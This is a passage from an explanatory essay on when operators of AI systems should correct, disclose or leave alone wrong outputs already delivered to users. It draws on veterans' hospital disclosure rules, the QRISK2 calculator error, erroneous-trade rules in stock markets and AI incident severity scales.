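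### When the consumer was told to verify

Many AI products warn users that answers may be wrong and tell them to check anything important. An operator could argue that a user who ignored the warning accepted the risk, so the operator owes no correction.

Suppose a landlord asks an AI assistant how much notice to give a tenant. Checking the answer would take £20 worth of his time, and acting on a wrong one would cost him £1,000. If one answer in 100 is wrong, checking prevents an average loss of only £10, so he reasonably doesn't bother. Checking would be worthwhile only if he thought the chance of an error was above 2%.

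The operator then discovers that every answer to this question has been wrong since an update in March. Checking is now worth £1,000 to the landlord, but he has no way of knowing that. He still has only the general warning, so his estimate is still 1%. A disclaimer can fairly share the risk of errors that neither side knows about. It becomes much weaker once the operator knows of a specific error and the consumer does not, because the operator has the one fact that would change the consumer's decision.

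The warning is a stronger reason to leave an output alone when checking it was already part of the consumer's job. A lawyer has to read a case before citing it in court, whatever an AI assistant said about it. Even then, an operator who left the output alone would be relying on every lawyer having read the case.

Some users will also try to verify an answer by asking the same model again. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) tested whether three small open models would retract wrong answers that contradicted knowledge they had shown separately. The best performer, Llama 3.1 8B, retracted about 26% of its wrong answers on one set of questions and 15% on another. The other two retracted between 1.5% and 13%. When the models did retract an answer, it was wrong at least 77% of the time. A retraction was therefore informative, but the absence of one was little reassurance that the answer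 was right. Larger and newer models may do better, but users would still have to think to ask.

### Fixing the system first

Suppose a bank's chatbot tells 500 customers a day the wrong overdraft fee, and 4,000 have already received the wrong answer. If all the bank's engineers work on the fix, it takes two days, and another 1,000 customers are misinformed. If half the engineers search the logs for affected customers instead, the fix takes four days, and another 2,000 are misinformed. Unless the first 4,000 are likely to lose a lot in the next two days, the bank should fix the chatbot before searching the logs.

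The bank may not have to choose between repairing the model and writing to customers, though. It could switch off the chatbot's answers about fees while the engineers work, which would keep it from misinforming more customers and make the repair much less urgent. Microsoft recommends that operators be able to take at least one containment step within 60 minutes, before they know the cause. The employees who write to customers are also unlikely to be the ones who repair the model.

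This argument justifies making the 4,000 customers wait only until the fix is finished. If the bank then moves its engineers to a new product, it can no longer cite the fix as its reason for leaving those customers uninformed.

### When doing nothing is right

For someone who weighs harm against cost, doing nothing is the right choice if at least one of these is true of every output the operator proposes to leave alone:

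1. The output had no harmful effect and is very unlikely to have one later.
2. Nothing the operator can still do would prevent, reduce or make up for the harm.
3. Every available response, including a cheap one such as a note in the file, would cost more or do more harm than it would prevent.

The reason for leaving an output alone can differ between recipients, but a reason that fits most of them does not cover the rest. Neither a general disclaimer nor an unfinished forward fix meets any of the conditions by itself. An unfinished fix is a reason to postpone the decision and set a date for it. Someone who thinks everyone affected has a claim to know would reject the third condition, and possibly all three.

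### Recorded inaction and neglect

An operator that has good reasons for doing nothing can look the same from outside as one that never investigated, since neither contacts anyone. But the first can show which outputs were wrong, what it believed about their effects and why it decided not to act. DZone, a website for software developers, describes a hypothetical company whose AI assistant advises people to use a dubious loophole to avoid transaction fees. The engineers correct the assistant's instructions and delete the logs of the affected sessions. When regulators ask what the assistant told its users, the company cannot show them, so nobody can confirm whether leaving the users alone was the right choice.

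The fintech company destroyed its records after it knew about the error, so it could no longer find out whether anyone needed help. The wellbeing chatbot's operator, by contrast, had decided before anything went wrong not to keep conversations.

Keeping a record need not take long. IF4IT's *Enterprise AI Governance Best Practices* lists decisions about notification and closure among the items an AI incident record should contain. RadarFirst's *Creating a Defensible AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) recommends noting severity and reversibility at the start, because they determine whether an organisation must notify people, stop the harm or roll back the system. RadarFirst sells incident-response software, so it has an interest in thorough records, but an operator also needs to know severity and reversibility to defend a decision to do nothing.

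The record should also state what would reopen the decision. Microsoft suggests monitoring an AI system after each stage of a repair to check that the repair holds, and setting explicit criteria for when to stop monitoring. An operator could monitor a decision about past outputs in the same way.

For the building forecasts, the operator might record that demand figures for 40 buildings were up to 15% too high for one week in March, that the control software discarded each figure within an hour, and that a check of six buildings found no other use of the figures. The operator would send no corrections. It would reopen the case if a customer reported a loss or if the forecasts appeared in a planning document, and a named manager would review the decision in June.

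The operator in this example didn't search all 40 buildings, and didn't need to if the software worked the same way in each. Not searching can be a reasoned decision when the reasons for leaving the outputs alone apply to all of them. If a customer later reports saving the forecasts and using them to choose a battery, the operator will know which assumption was wrong and can ask the other customers whether they did the same.

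## The case for telling everyone affected

Suppose a recipe assistant tells 10,000 people that a sauce contains no nuts when it does. An operator that weighs harm against cost might write only to people whose earlier questions mentioned an allergy. An operator that leaves delivered outputs alone would correct the recipe and write to nobody. On the third view, the operator should tell all 10,000, because each recipient knows whether they cook for someone with a nut allergy, while the operator can only guess that perhaps 1% do.

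Supporters argue that recipients are entitled to know that something they relied on was wrong. They add that recipients know their own circumstances better than the operator does, and that an operator judging its own error has an incentive to find it minor.

### What recipients are owed

The argument that affected people are entitled to know is most developed in medicine. Virginia Ashby Sharpe, a medical ethicist who helped write the disclosure policy for American veterans' hospitals, presented it to hospital staff in *Disclosure of Adverse Events to Patients* (National Center for Ethics in Health Care, 2008). She argued that patients need accurate information to make decisions about their care, that practitioners have implicitly promised to act in their patients' interests, and that treatment depends on trust. She also argued from consequences, since a patient who learns of an error promptly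 can start treatment that limits the harm.

Someone who weighs harm against cost can accept both the argument from consequences and the argument that people know their own circumstances. If recipients of the nut warning can tell at once whether it matters to them, warning everyone prevents more harm than having the operator guess who is at risk. The argument from entitlement is different because it applies even when telling people prevents no harm. A woman in Sheffield who learned of the screening error only after giving birth could still claim that she was owed the truth about the result she had relied on.

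Adding a term to the earlier rule helps to locate the disagreement. Let *v* be the worth to each recipient of being told, apart from any harm that telling prevents. The operator should then tell a recipient when

*p* × *r* × *L* + *v* > *c* + *h*.

In the worked example of 10,000 bad outputs, an immediate notice to each of the 8,000 lower-risk people cost £4.50 and prevented £2 of harm. If being told is worth more than £2.50 to each of them, the operator should include them all. Many people would value it at more than that for a medical result and less for a film recommendation. A strict defender of entitlement would refuse to put a price on *v*, the value of being told, because a person's right to know should not depend on the cost of notifying them.

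### An operator judging its own error

The operator makes the estimates in that rule and usually gains from low ones. Hospitals offer some evidence of how people use such discretion. The VA Office of Inspector General reported in *Institutional Disclosure Policy Requirements Should Be Clarified* (2024) that leaders at some veterans' hospitals failed to hold disclosure meetings that the policy appeared to require. In one case a resident had pulled the wrong tooth, and in others patients had been injured in falls, with injuries such as broken hips. Some leaders believed they could choose whether to hold the meetings. Some had not told relatives about old events because they did not want to bring back painful memories for no real benefit.

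Those leaders may have been sincere, but silence also spared them a difficult conversation, and the relatives had no chance to say what they would have preferred.

A duty to tell everyone affected removes much of this discretion, because the operator cannot avoid disclosure by calling an error minor. But the operator still decides whether an output was wrong.

Operators may also overestimate what they gain from silence. After the University of Michigan Health System began disclosing harmful errors and offering compensation, its lawsuits and liability costs fell by roughly 60%, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Followup to Our Disclosure and Apology Tip of the Week* (2010). Malpractice claims were also falling in Michigan late in the study, so the programme may not have caused the whole drop. A notice sent to thousands of people without an offer of compensation could still attract claims,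 as Bayer's recall of Baycol did.

### The Veterans Health Administration's rules

The most developed policy of this kind dates from the Veterans Health Administration's *Disclosure of Adverse Events to Patients* (2008). The administration, or VHA, runs about 150 hospitals for American military veterans. Its directive recognised a "presumptive obligation" to disclose adverse events that harm patients, so telling is the default and anyone who favours silence has to justify it. The replacement, the Veterans Health Administration's *Disclosure of Adverse Events to Patients* (2012), a handbook, retained the presumption and the same three kinds of disclosure:

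- Clinical disclosure: someone on the treating team tells the patient as part of ordinary care, generally within 24 hours. A nurse might explain that a patient feels light-headed after receiving two painkiller tablets instead of one.
- Institutional disclosure: hospital leaders meet the patient or family after an event that caused, or will probably cause, death or serious injury. They apologise, explain the facts and describe how to claim compensation.
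- Large-scale disclosure: central officials coordinate notices to many patients after a fault in a system, such as poorly disinfected equipment.

Large-scale disclosure most closely resembles the problem an AI operator faces. Under the Veterans Health Administration's (VHA) 2012 handbook, a panel of experts assesses the risk. If the panel finds the risk negligible, the VHA closes the case, and if it finds the risk clinically significant, the VHA tells the patients. If the panel cannot determine the risk, a Clinical Review Board considers whether there are other reasons to disclose, including how disclosure would benefit or burden patients, how much it would take away from other patients' care, and how the decision would look to outsiders. The lawyers on the board have no vote, and the chair must report any dissenting votes with their reasons. A senior official then makes the decision.

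This procedure takes the decision away from the hospital that made the mistake, though everyone with a vote still works for the VHA. It can also be slow. In *Evaluating the implementation of a national disclosure policy for large-scale adverse events*, Maguire, Bokhour and colleagues (2016) conducted 97 interviews about nine VHA events, which each affected 168 to 6,805 patients. One hospital director waited weeks for approval of the letters and felt the delay made the hospital look as if it was hiding something.

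Even the VHA does not tell patients everything. On the call where Sharpe spoke, a colleague said it would be absurd to phone a discharged patient about a vitamin that staff had forgotten to give the week before. The 2012 handbook likewise exempts minor harms that staff discover after the patient's care has ended, if they have no implications for future health. The stated reason is that needless worry or confusion generally outweighs the benefit of respecting the patient's right to information. The VHA therefore weighs that right against the harm of telling, which a strict defender of entitlement would not accept.

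The VA Office of Inspector General found parts of the policy unclear. The 2018 directive then in force required disclosure of "sentinel events", a hospital accreditor's term for events that cause death or severe or permanent harm. It did not make clear whether every such event required a meeting with hospital leaders, and the accreditor had since extended the term to some harm to staff and visitors. Some hospitals held meetings they may not have needed to, including one after a patient hurt a heel jumping down a few steps. The VHA had drafted a revision by January 2024.

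An AI operator that promised to tell "everyone affected" would need to define "affected" carefully. The phrase could mean everyone who received the output, everyone who relied on it, or everyone who lost something because of it.

### The one-in-10,000 guideline

Fierce Healthcare reported that the VHA's board used a guideline favouring disclosure when at least one patient in 10,000 could expect health effects that required treatment or would cause serious illness if untreated. The threshold comes from a matrix and a flow chart attached to the 2008 directive.

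A board member using the matrix first decides whether the effect would be clinically significant, meaning it would cause harm or illness or call for testing, monitoring or treatment. If not, the VHA has no duty to disclose, however likely the effect is. If the effect is significant, there is a presumption in favour of disclosure only if its probability is at least one in 10,000. The board could depart from either result for ethical, clinical or other reasons.

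The 2008 directive offered the matrix only as an example and a "starting point", and did not explain the choice of 10,000. The VHA rescinded the directive in October 2012, and the handbook that replaced it contains no numerical threshold. The inspector general's account of the 2018 directive mentions no such figure either, although that account concerns individual patients rather than large-scale events. One in 10,000 therefore appears to have been a guideline from 2008 to 2012, and citing it as a current rule would require evidence that the VHA restored it.

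### What it would mean for five million people

If five million people received a harmful AI output, the guideline would create a presumption in favour of telling them only if the operator expected at least 500 of them to need treatment.

Hospitals seldom deal with numbers like these. In the largest medical disclosure as of 2014, a small Las Vegas clinic had to notify 40,000 patients, according to ECRI's *Large-Scale Disclosure Event Can Happen to Healthcare Organizations of Any Size* (2014).

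| Event | People notified | Number expected to need treatment at one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest of the nine VHA events | 168 | 0.02 |
| Largest of the nine VHA events | 6,805 | 0.7 |
| Las Vegas clinic | 40,000 | 4 |
| Hypothetical AI output | 5,000,000 | 500 |

A risk just below the guideline would probably have harmed nobody in the VHA's events, but it would harm hundreds among five million recipients. An operator could account for this by setting its threshold as an expected number of people harmed instead of a probability. But if it told everyone whenever it expected one person to need treatment, it would write to five million people when each faced a one-in-five-million risk.

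The guideline can also demand more than weighing harm against cost would. At £4.50 each, including the harm the notices themselves cause, notifying five million people would cost £22.5 million. If the notices prevented 40% of the 500 cases, each case prevented would cost £112,500. That might be reasonable for liver failure but not for a rash, yet the guideline applies equally to both if they need treatment. Even if in-app messages were free to send, each case prevented would still cost £75,000 if £3 of the £4.50 is the recipients' worry and wasted time.

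An operator would often struggle to estimate the probability. The VHA's board took it from medical literature or, failing that, from expert opinion, but an operator will rarely find a study of how many people act on a particular wrong answer. Many AI cases would therefore go to the board as indeterminate under the 2012 procedure. The guideline also covers only health, so it would not require an operator to tell anyone about a wrong tax answer that cost one recipient in ten £500.

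### When harm is very unlikely

Denise Dudzinski, a bioethicist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues argued for telling patients even when the risk is well below any such threshold. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2010), they concluded that "disclosure should be the norm, even when the probability of harm is extremely low", as quoted in Infection Control Today's *VA's Adverse Medical Events Disclosure Policy is Lauded* (2010). They reasoned that an institution's obligation to be transparent and to remedy unexpected harm outweighs the risks that disclosure brings to the institution.

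In Health Imaging's interview *Ethics of disclosing seemingly harmless adverse events*, Dudzinski said that she and her colleagues had included expense in their analysis of harms and benefits and still found disclosure warranted. They also accepted, as Patient Safety Solutions notes, that the psychological harm of a notice may sometimes be more serious than the physical risk.

That concession makes the argument harder to defend. A duty of transparency can outweigh a hospital's fear for its reputation, but it less obviously outweighs the distress of patients who would have been fine, since a notice meant to respect them is what upsets them. Dudzinski's answer is partly to match the method of disclosure to the risk. When physical harm is unlikely, a hospital can send a letter and give patients an easy way to speak to an official. When harm is more probable and more severe, staff should contact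 every patient personally and at the same time. How much distress remains is a factual question that researchers have studied by surveying recipients, as in *Patients' experiences with disclosure of a large-scale adverse event*.

Dudzinski and her colleagues praised the VHA's policy but warned that the board might rely too heavily on the one-in-10,000 threshold, Fierce Healthcare reported. A hospital usually has firm evidence of harm only after an investigation or look-back is under way, so it may have to tell patients before it knows the probability, when a precise threshold is little help. A board that hears an early estimate of one in 12,000 might treat the question as settled, although the true figure could easily be one in 6,000.

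Co-author Mary Beth Foglia worked at the VHA's own ethics centre, which is a reason to discount the praise a little but makes the criticism more credible. The 2012 handbook lists the article in its references but gives no reason for dropping the figure.

### From a hospital to a chatbot

A man who realises he has given a tourist wrong directions should call after her if she is still within earshot, but few people would expect him to phone every hotel in town to find her. A guide she had paid would owe her a greater effort to correct the same mistake.

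Some of Sharpe's reasons apply to AI better than others. Anyone making a decision needs accurate information, whether it comes from a doctor or a chatbot. But a hospital has taken responsibility for its patients' care, while the company behind a general chatbot has usually made no promise to act in each user's interests. A company that sells its chatbot as a health coach or financial adviser, and invites people to depend on it, is closer to the hospital's position.

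By the VHA's standard, a company that gave users a general warning to expect mistakes should still tell them about a fault it could have prevented. The VHA makes an exception to disclosure for complications that staff discussed with the patient before treatment. But the exception does not apply if the complication was preventable, and staff should still talk to the patient about what happened.

Anonymous users are hard to notify. The VHA has patients' names, addresses and medical records, but even hospitals have to decide when they have tried hard enough to reach people. *How do we know when we have done enough?* (Alfandre, Foglia and Holodniy, 2025) addresses that question. The operator of an anonymous chatbot has no such contact details, and users may not want it to have them. A notice can also expose private information, for example if a user's family reads an email correcting advice about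 addiction treatment. For similar reasons, American law restricts VHA disclosures that would reveal a patient's HIV infection or substance abuse treatment to someone else.

Chatbots give too many wrong answers by chance for an operator to send a notice about each one. The Veterans Health Administration starts its large-scale disclosure process only when staff find a fault in a system that affects multiple patients. An AI operator could do the same, telling everyone affected when a fault misled many people in the same way, and correcting chance mistakes inside the conversations where it finds them. The reason for treating the two differently is practical, and a person who relied on a chance mistake still has as good a claim to know as anyone else.

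### Whether telling commits the operator to repair

Many of the five million people in the earlier example would have relied on a wrong answer without losing anything. They might be entitled to know, but there would be nothing to repair. The VHA similarly separates disclosure from compensation. Its hospitals must disclose deaths and serious injuries whether or not anyone made an error, and leaders must explain how to claim compensation, but they may not promise that the patient will receive any. After a large-scale event, the VHA may also offer testing and treatment.

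Dudzinski and her colleagues pair transparency with repair, and with good reason, because a notice alone leaves the recipient to fix the problem. Someone who learns that a chatbot's tax advice was wrong may have to amend a return, pay a penalty and hire an accountant, all because of the operator's mistake.

An operator would have a stronger reason not to send notices if each one committed it to paying for the consequences. It is safer to require the notice first and settle claims separately, as long as the notice explains what recipients can do and how to make a claim.

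An operator can also repair an error without telling anyone. The company whose pricing model overcharged five million customers by 50p each could credit their accounts and never mention it. That might satisfy someone who only weighs harm, but anyone who thinks the customers are entitled to know would want at least a line on the bill explaining the credit.

### Public notice without individual contact

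An operator that cannot reach people individually, or finds it too expensive, can still announce the error publicly. In medicine, a public announcement normally accompanies individual contact. A 2009 article by Chafe and colleagues, summarised by Patient Safety Solutions, advised hospitals to announce errors early, even before they know all the details, so that people hear from the hospital rather than the media. The hospital should still contact each patient, and can use a website or telephone line for updates.

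When a chatbot's users are anonymous, a public notice may be the only way to reach them. It should let readers work out whether the error affects them. The recipe assistant's operator could name the sauce, give the dates when the answer was wrong, and say that the sauce contains nuts. A notice that mentioned only "inaccuracies in some recipes" would be too vague to help people with allergies.

Public notice addresses the operator's conflict of interest well, because journalists, regulators and customers can check whether the operator was right to call an error minor. It does less for recipients who never see the notice and have no reason to look for a correction to an answer that seemed fine.

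Posting a correction only on a website is harder to defend when users have accounts. A company that emails its customers about new features would struggle to explain why it could not email them the correction too.

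## How severity is measured and where the threshold falls

Unless an operator tells everyone about every error, it has to decide which errors are serious enough to act on. It can measure how far the output was from the right answer, ask whether the error changed a decision, or rate the harm on a scale. The best-documented examples of the first two methods come from American stock markets and English medicine. Researchers have built harm scales for AI mainly to study incidents, so an operator would have to adapt them.

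### The size of the error

On June 3, 2024, a software problem caused about a dozen trades in Berkshire Hathaway shares to go through at $185.10. The shares had closed the previous Friday at $627,400. Fortune (2024) reported that the New York Stock Exchange said it would cancel any trade made at or below $603,718.30 between 9:50 and 9:51 that morning. That cut-off is 3% below $622,390.

American markets call such trades "clearly erroneous". Officials compare each trade with a reference price, normally the price of the previous sale, and cancel the trade if the difference reaches a set percentage. The current percentages are in *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, a rule of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers.

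| Reference price or event | Normal hours | Outside normal hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Over $25, up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

The percentages for normal hours now apply to few trades, mainly in securities without price bands, such as rights and warrants. For most stocks, the markets set price bands during the day and block trades outside them, and since October 2022 they have normally let trades inside the bands stand. The markets expect to add overnight bands, generally set at 20%, on December 6, 2026, under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026).

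The percentages are fixed in advance so that traders know which trades will stand and officials have less room to choose, as NYSE Arca, another exchange, explained in the Federal Register (2022). The exchanges had tightened their rules after the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about 20 minutes. Some firms' automated trading systems shut down that afternoon. In deciding what to do next, the firms considered, among other things, that the exchanges might cancel their trades, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

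A fixed percentage also allows quick decisions. FINRA's officials generally have to act within 30 minutes of learning about a trade. NYSE Arca kept the last sale as its reference price because calculating a five-minute average could make the review too slow.

Only some of these reasons apply to AI. Cancelling a trade takes something away from the person on the other side, who may already have sold the shares, whereas few people lose anything when an operator corrects a chatbot's wrong answer. Recipients therefore have less need to know in advance which errors the operator will correct. But the case for limiting the operator's discretion is at least as strong, because an AI operator is usually judging its own mistake.

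The size of an error is a good measure of its severity in trading because it translates directly into loss. Someone who sold 100 shares at $90 each when they were worth $100 lost $1,000. An AI system that fills in invoices or quotes prices makes similar errors, so its operator could reasonably use a percentage threshold. That would be a poor test for a kidney-function score, where a 3-point error can matter more than a 15-point one.

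The operator also needs the right answer to measure the error against. Suppose a company's stock closes at $5 and the company then merges every ten shares into one. Each new share should be worth $50, but the market opens at $5 by mistake. If officials used the opening price as the reference, every trade at $5 would look correct. NYSE Arca's rule lets an officer use $50 instead. An AI operator that reruns old inputs on a repaired model could also measure against a wrong answer, since the repaired model may still make errors.

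The Berkshire cancellations also left out people who had reacted to the false price. Customers of Interactive Brokers saw the apparent crash and placed orders to buy. When trading resumed nearly two hours later, the price rose to $741,941, and some of their orders went through near that peak, according to Finance Magnates' *Interactive Brokers Faces $48M Loss Following NYSE Trading Error*. NYSE cancelled only the trades at the low prices. The broker covered much of its customers' losses and lost $48 million, as Bloomberg's *Interactive Brokers Books $48 Million Loss on NYSE Glitch* (2024) reported. An operator that looks only at the wrong output can miss harm that comes from how people acted on it.

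### Whether the error changed a decision

QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. Many general practitioners (GPs) in England used a version built into SystmOne, medical-records software made by TPP. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports TPP's explanation that the calculator was missing some clinical codes before it was added to SystmOne, and that mistakes in translating codes between coding systems made the problem worse. From 2009, the calculator could therefore misread a patient's record and produce the wrong score. A doctor who cleared the form and typed in the details by hand avoided the error. The case resembles an AI error because a predictive algorithm produced the scores, but the fault lay in the clinical codes, not in the formula.

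TPP identified the error in April 2016, disabled the calculator in May and fixed it by June 9. TPP estimated that the error had affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices.

In a letter of advice reproduced in Pulse's *In full*, NHS England told the practices that the average gap between the old and new scores appeared to be relatively small. The main danger was to patients whose scores had crossed a threshold at which doctors usually consider treatment. National guidance recommended offering statins, which lower cholesterol, to people with a risk above 10% if lifestyle changes had not worked or were unsuitable. For people with mildly raised blood pressure, the threshold for drug treatment was 20%. A change from 9% to 11% could therefore matter more than a change from 25% to 35%.

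NHS England asked practices to review patients in this order:

1. Patients not on statins whose score had gone from below 20% to 20% or more, along with those who had scored below 20% but had a condition that calls for statins regardless of the score.
2. Patients not on statins whose score had gone from below 10% to between 10% and 20%.
3. Patients on statins whose score had gone from 10% or more to below 10%.
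4. Patients with high blood pressure, but not on medication for it, whose score had gone from below 20% to 20% or more.

This put people who might be missing out on statins ahead of people who might be taking them unnecessarily. That is sensible if failing to prevent a heart attack is worse than prescribing an unneeded pill, but ranking patients by the size of the error would have produced a different order.

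Grant Ingrams, a GP who represented the profession on IT matters, said in Digital Health's *MHRA issues alert over QRisk2 calculator in TPP* (2016) that doctors had to see whether the change was significant and whether they would have made a different decision at the time. NHS England's groups used a slightly different test, based on each patient's current score. The two tests can give different results, partly because the threshold for statins was 20% until 2014.

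Suppose the calculator gave a patient 8% in 2012 when the right figure was 12%. Both figures were below the 20% threshold, so the error changed nothing that year. By 2016 the threshold was 10%, and a new score of 13% would put the patient in the second group. The current score is better for deciding treatment, since the doctor can still change what happens next, but the score at the time is better for judging whether the error caused past harm, which would matter for an apology or compensation.

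The new score also reflected changes in a patient's age and health since the original calculation, so someone could enter a priority group mainly by getting older. A doctor deciding whether to offer a statin could use the new score as it was, but an operator measuring the harm caused by the error would have to separate the error's effect from those changes.

A single official threshold can miss patients' own decisions. Someone who declined statins at a score of 11% might have accepted them at 19%, but because both scores are between 10% and 20%, she would have been in none of the four groups unless she had one of the conditions in the first. AI operators will often face this problem, since a loan applicant or chatbot user may have a personal cut-off that the operator doesn't know about.

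### The cost and timing of the reviews

NHS England expected an average practice to have up to about 100 patients to review. Many would need only a phone call or a look at their records. TPP sent practices lists of affected patients on June 9, 2016. On June 16 and 29, NHS Digital, which handled the health service's data, sent lists to practices that used other software, covering affected patients who had since moved to them.

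Payment came much later. Under NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017), practices could claim £6.50 per affected patient from February 28, 2017, with TPP providing the money. If practices claimed for all 270,000 patients, the total would be

270,000 × £6.50 = £1,755,000.

The £1,755,000 total is an upper limit based on the highest reported number of patients. A practice with 100 of these patients would receive £650. At five minutes per record, reviewing their records would take more than eight hours, not counting calls or appointments. NHS England described the payment as a contribution to practices' costs, so the total does not measure the full cost of the look-back.

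To be paid, a practice had to review the records, tell patients the resulting plan and submit its claim by May 31, 2017. It then had until October 31 to start any needed treatment and declare how many patients it had reviewed and how many needed a consultation. NHS England could reclaim the money from a practice that did not submit this declaration. The October deadline came about a year and a half after TPP had identified the error. Some patients had seen their doctors long before then, but others could have remained on the wrong treatment that whole time.

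### Patients already taking statins

Doctors could not work out the correct original score for patients already on statins by running the repaired calculator, because it used recent data and the statins had lowered those patients' cholesterol.

Suppose a patient had a risk score of 14% in 2012, began taking statins, and had a score of 8% in 2016. The first score may have been wrong, or it may have been right and the statins then lowered the risk. The 2016 score fits both explanations, so the doctor cannot use it to determine whether the patient needed the drug.

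NHS England advised doctors to explain that nobody knew the patient's correct untreated score. The patient could continue taking statins or try stopping. Anyone who stopped could have the score checked every year and restart statins if it rose above 10%.

AI systems can create the same difficulty when people act on their outputs. If a school's AI system flags a student as likely to fail, a tutor helps, and the student passes, the result does not show whether the flag was wrong. An operator that kept the original inputs could rerun them on the repaired system, but it still could not observe whether the student would have passed without the tutor.

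### Who needed an appointment and who needed to know

TPP said that only a "handful" of patients, those the error had moved across a treatment threshold, would have to see their GP again. If that meant five patients in each practice, the 2,600 practices would still need 13,000 appointments. TPP also had a reason to describe the consequences as small, because the error was in its software and it was considering compensating the practices.

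NHS England set a wider standard for telling people. Doctors were to inform everyone who had received a "clinically significant erroneous risk score", explain how the error had happened, and discuss what it meant for their care. They could do some of this gradually, when patients came in for other reasons. The medicines regulator, the MHRA (2016), went further still, saying in a statement updated on June 9 that GPs would contact patients who had received incorrect scores and identify those who might benefit from reassessment.

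TPP's "handful" and NHS England's advice are compatible, because informing a patient doesn't require an appointment. But NHS England's letter did not define "clinically significant". If the term covered only errors that moved a patient across a treatment threshold, many people with wrong scores would not be told. If it also covered large errors that didn't, the patient who had declined statins at 11% would have a claim to be told.

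The case suggests that an operator needs a separate threshold for each response, as the formula for weighing harm against the burden of responding implies. The threshold would be low for a note in the file and higher for an appointment, which takes time away from other patients.

### Rating harm when there is no numerical error

Suppose a chatbot tells someone that it is safe to stop taking an antidepressant overnight. The answer is wrong, but the size of the error can't be measured in points or percent. The operator also may not know whether the person was deciding whether to stop. The operator therefore has to judge severity by the harm the answer could cause.

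The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a published severity scale to rate incidents in 13 categories of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy infringement and psychological harm. Each category has five levels, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), with level 4 meaning severe. One incident can receive high ratings in several categories. Ten of the categories come from a framework by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* listed severity as a future feature, and the tracker added measurable criteria for each level.

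A language model assigns the ratings from reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of voluntary submissions. Mylius (2025) built the tool that does this and described it in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. The model first summarises an incident and identifies the harms that the reports describe. In a separate step, it rates the severity of those harms using only structured information about them, because commentary in the original reports had led to misclassifications. The tool stores a short justification for every rating, so a person can check where the model went wrong.

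An operator could use this method for delivered outputs. For the antidepressant advice, it would rate the potential physical and psychological harm, note that the financial harm was negligible, and act on the highest rating. But a single cut-off, such as level 3 in any category, would be hard to defend because Mylius does not claim that a given level is equally bad in every category. Level 3 for privacy could be much milder or much worse than level 3 for money. The operator would need a cut-off for each category, with examples from its own product.

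The tracker also rates only harm already reported, and its negligible level includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. An operator that discovers an error may not have any reports yet. If it used the scale unchanged, the operator would initially rate the antidepressant advice at level 1, when it still had the best chance of preventing harm. It should rate what could plausibly happen to the people who received the advice and revise the rating as reports arrive.

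### Small errors that add up to a different decision

A percentage cut-off does not account for quantity. Under a 3% rule, someone who sells 100,000 shares worth $100 each at 2.9% below the reference price loses $290,000 and cannot have the trade cancelled. Someone who sells ten of the shares at 3% below loses $30 and can have the trade cancelled.

Asking whether an error changed a decision can miss harm when several errors affect the same person. For example, a lender might add three AI scores and approve anyone whose total is at least 60. If each score is 2 points too low, an applicant who should get 62 gets 56 and is rejected. Correcting any one score would raise the total only to 58, so a team investigating the errors one at a time would conclude that none of them changed the decision. Correcting all three would get the applicant the loan. The lender can avoid this mistake by rerunning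 the decision with every known error corrected.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that its severity scale rates individual incidents and so misses harm that builds up across many of them, such as job losses. A companion chatbot that discourages a lonely user from seeing friends might never send a message rated above level 1. The operator could notice the pattern only by rating the whole series of conversations.

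### Errors concentrated in one group

Suppose a risk score is wrong by an average of 0.2 percentage points across 100,000 patients. The error might be trivial if everyone's score were slightly off. But the average would be the same if 98,000 scores were correct and the other 2,000, all belonging to patients with one rare condition, were wrong by 10 percentage points.

The QRISK2 error may have been uneven in this way, since missing or mistranslated codes would affect only patients whose records contained those codes. The small average gap reported in NHS England's letter does not rule this out. The treatment thresholds gave some protection, because the reviewers looked for individual patients who had crossed them.

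Some investments fell much further than others in the flash crash. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index of large American companies was about 9% below the previous day's close. But more than a quarter of exchange-traded funds, baskets of investments that trade like shares, briefly lost over half their value. Schapiro (2010), in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, told senators that these funds made up about 70% of the securities whose trades the exchanges cancelled. Anyone judging the damage by the index would have greatly underestimated how much people lost by selling the funds.

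Errors concentrated in one group can do more harm when many organisations use the same AI model. If a hiring model underrates applicants who took career breaks, one employer might see a few missed interviews, but the applicants could lose interviews at every company that uses the model. An operator that knows enough about its recipients should therefore break down errors by group before it applies a threshold.

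### Raters who disagree

In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read reports of ten incidents and rated each incident in ten harm categories. Their agreement on severity was 0.31 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random scoring would produce. This is a weak result, given that the measure penalises small disagreements less than large ones. The score may understate their agreement, because most incidents cause only a few kinds of harm and the measure gives little credit when both reviewers choose a very common rating such as "negligible".

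Several language models matched or exceeded that figure when the researchers compared the models' ratings with those the two reviewers had agreed on after discussion. This makes automated rating look practical, but the reviewers' own figure was low. Mylius's earlier spot-checks of the tracker suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

A small difference in severity ratings can decide whether people hear about an error, since an operator that notifies recipients at level 3 won't tell them about an error rated 2. A model's classifications may also vary between runs. When the researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5 three times on the same incidents, its average consistency across the tracker's five kinds of classification was only 69%, even though it was among the models that agreed best with the reviewers on severity. The figure for Claude Opus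 4.6 was 94%.

An operator could have two people rate any fault that a model scores near the cut-off, and look more closely if they disagree. If there is no time for that, the operator can decide based on how much effort the response would take. Acting on the higher rating is easy if it only means adding a correction to a chat, but telephoning 50,000 people because one rater gave a 3 would be harder to justify.

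### Thresholds chosen after the event

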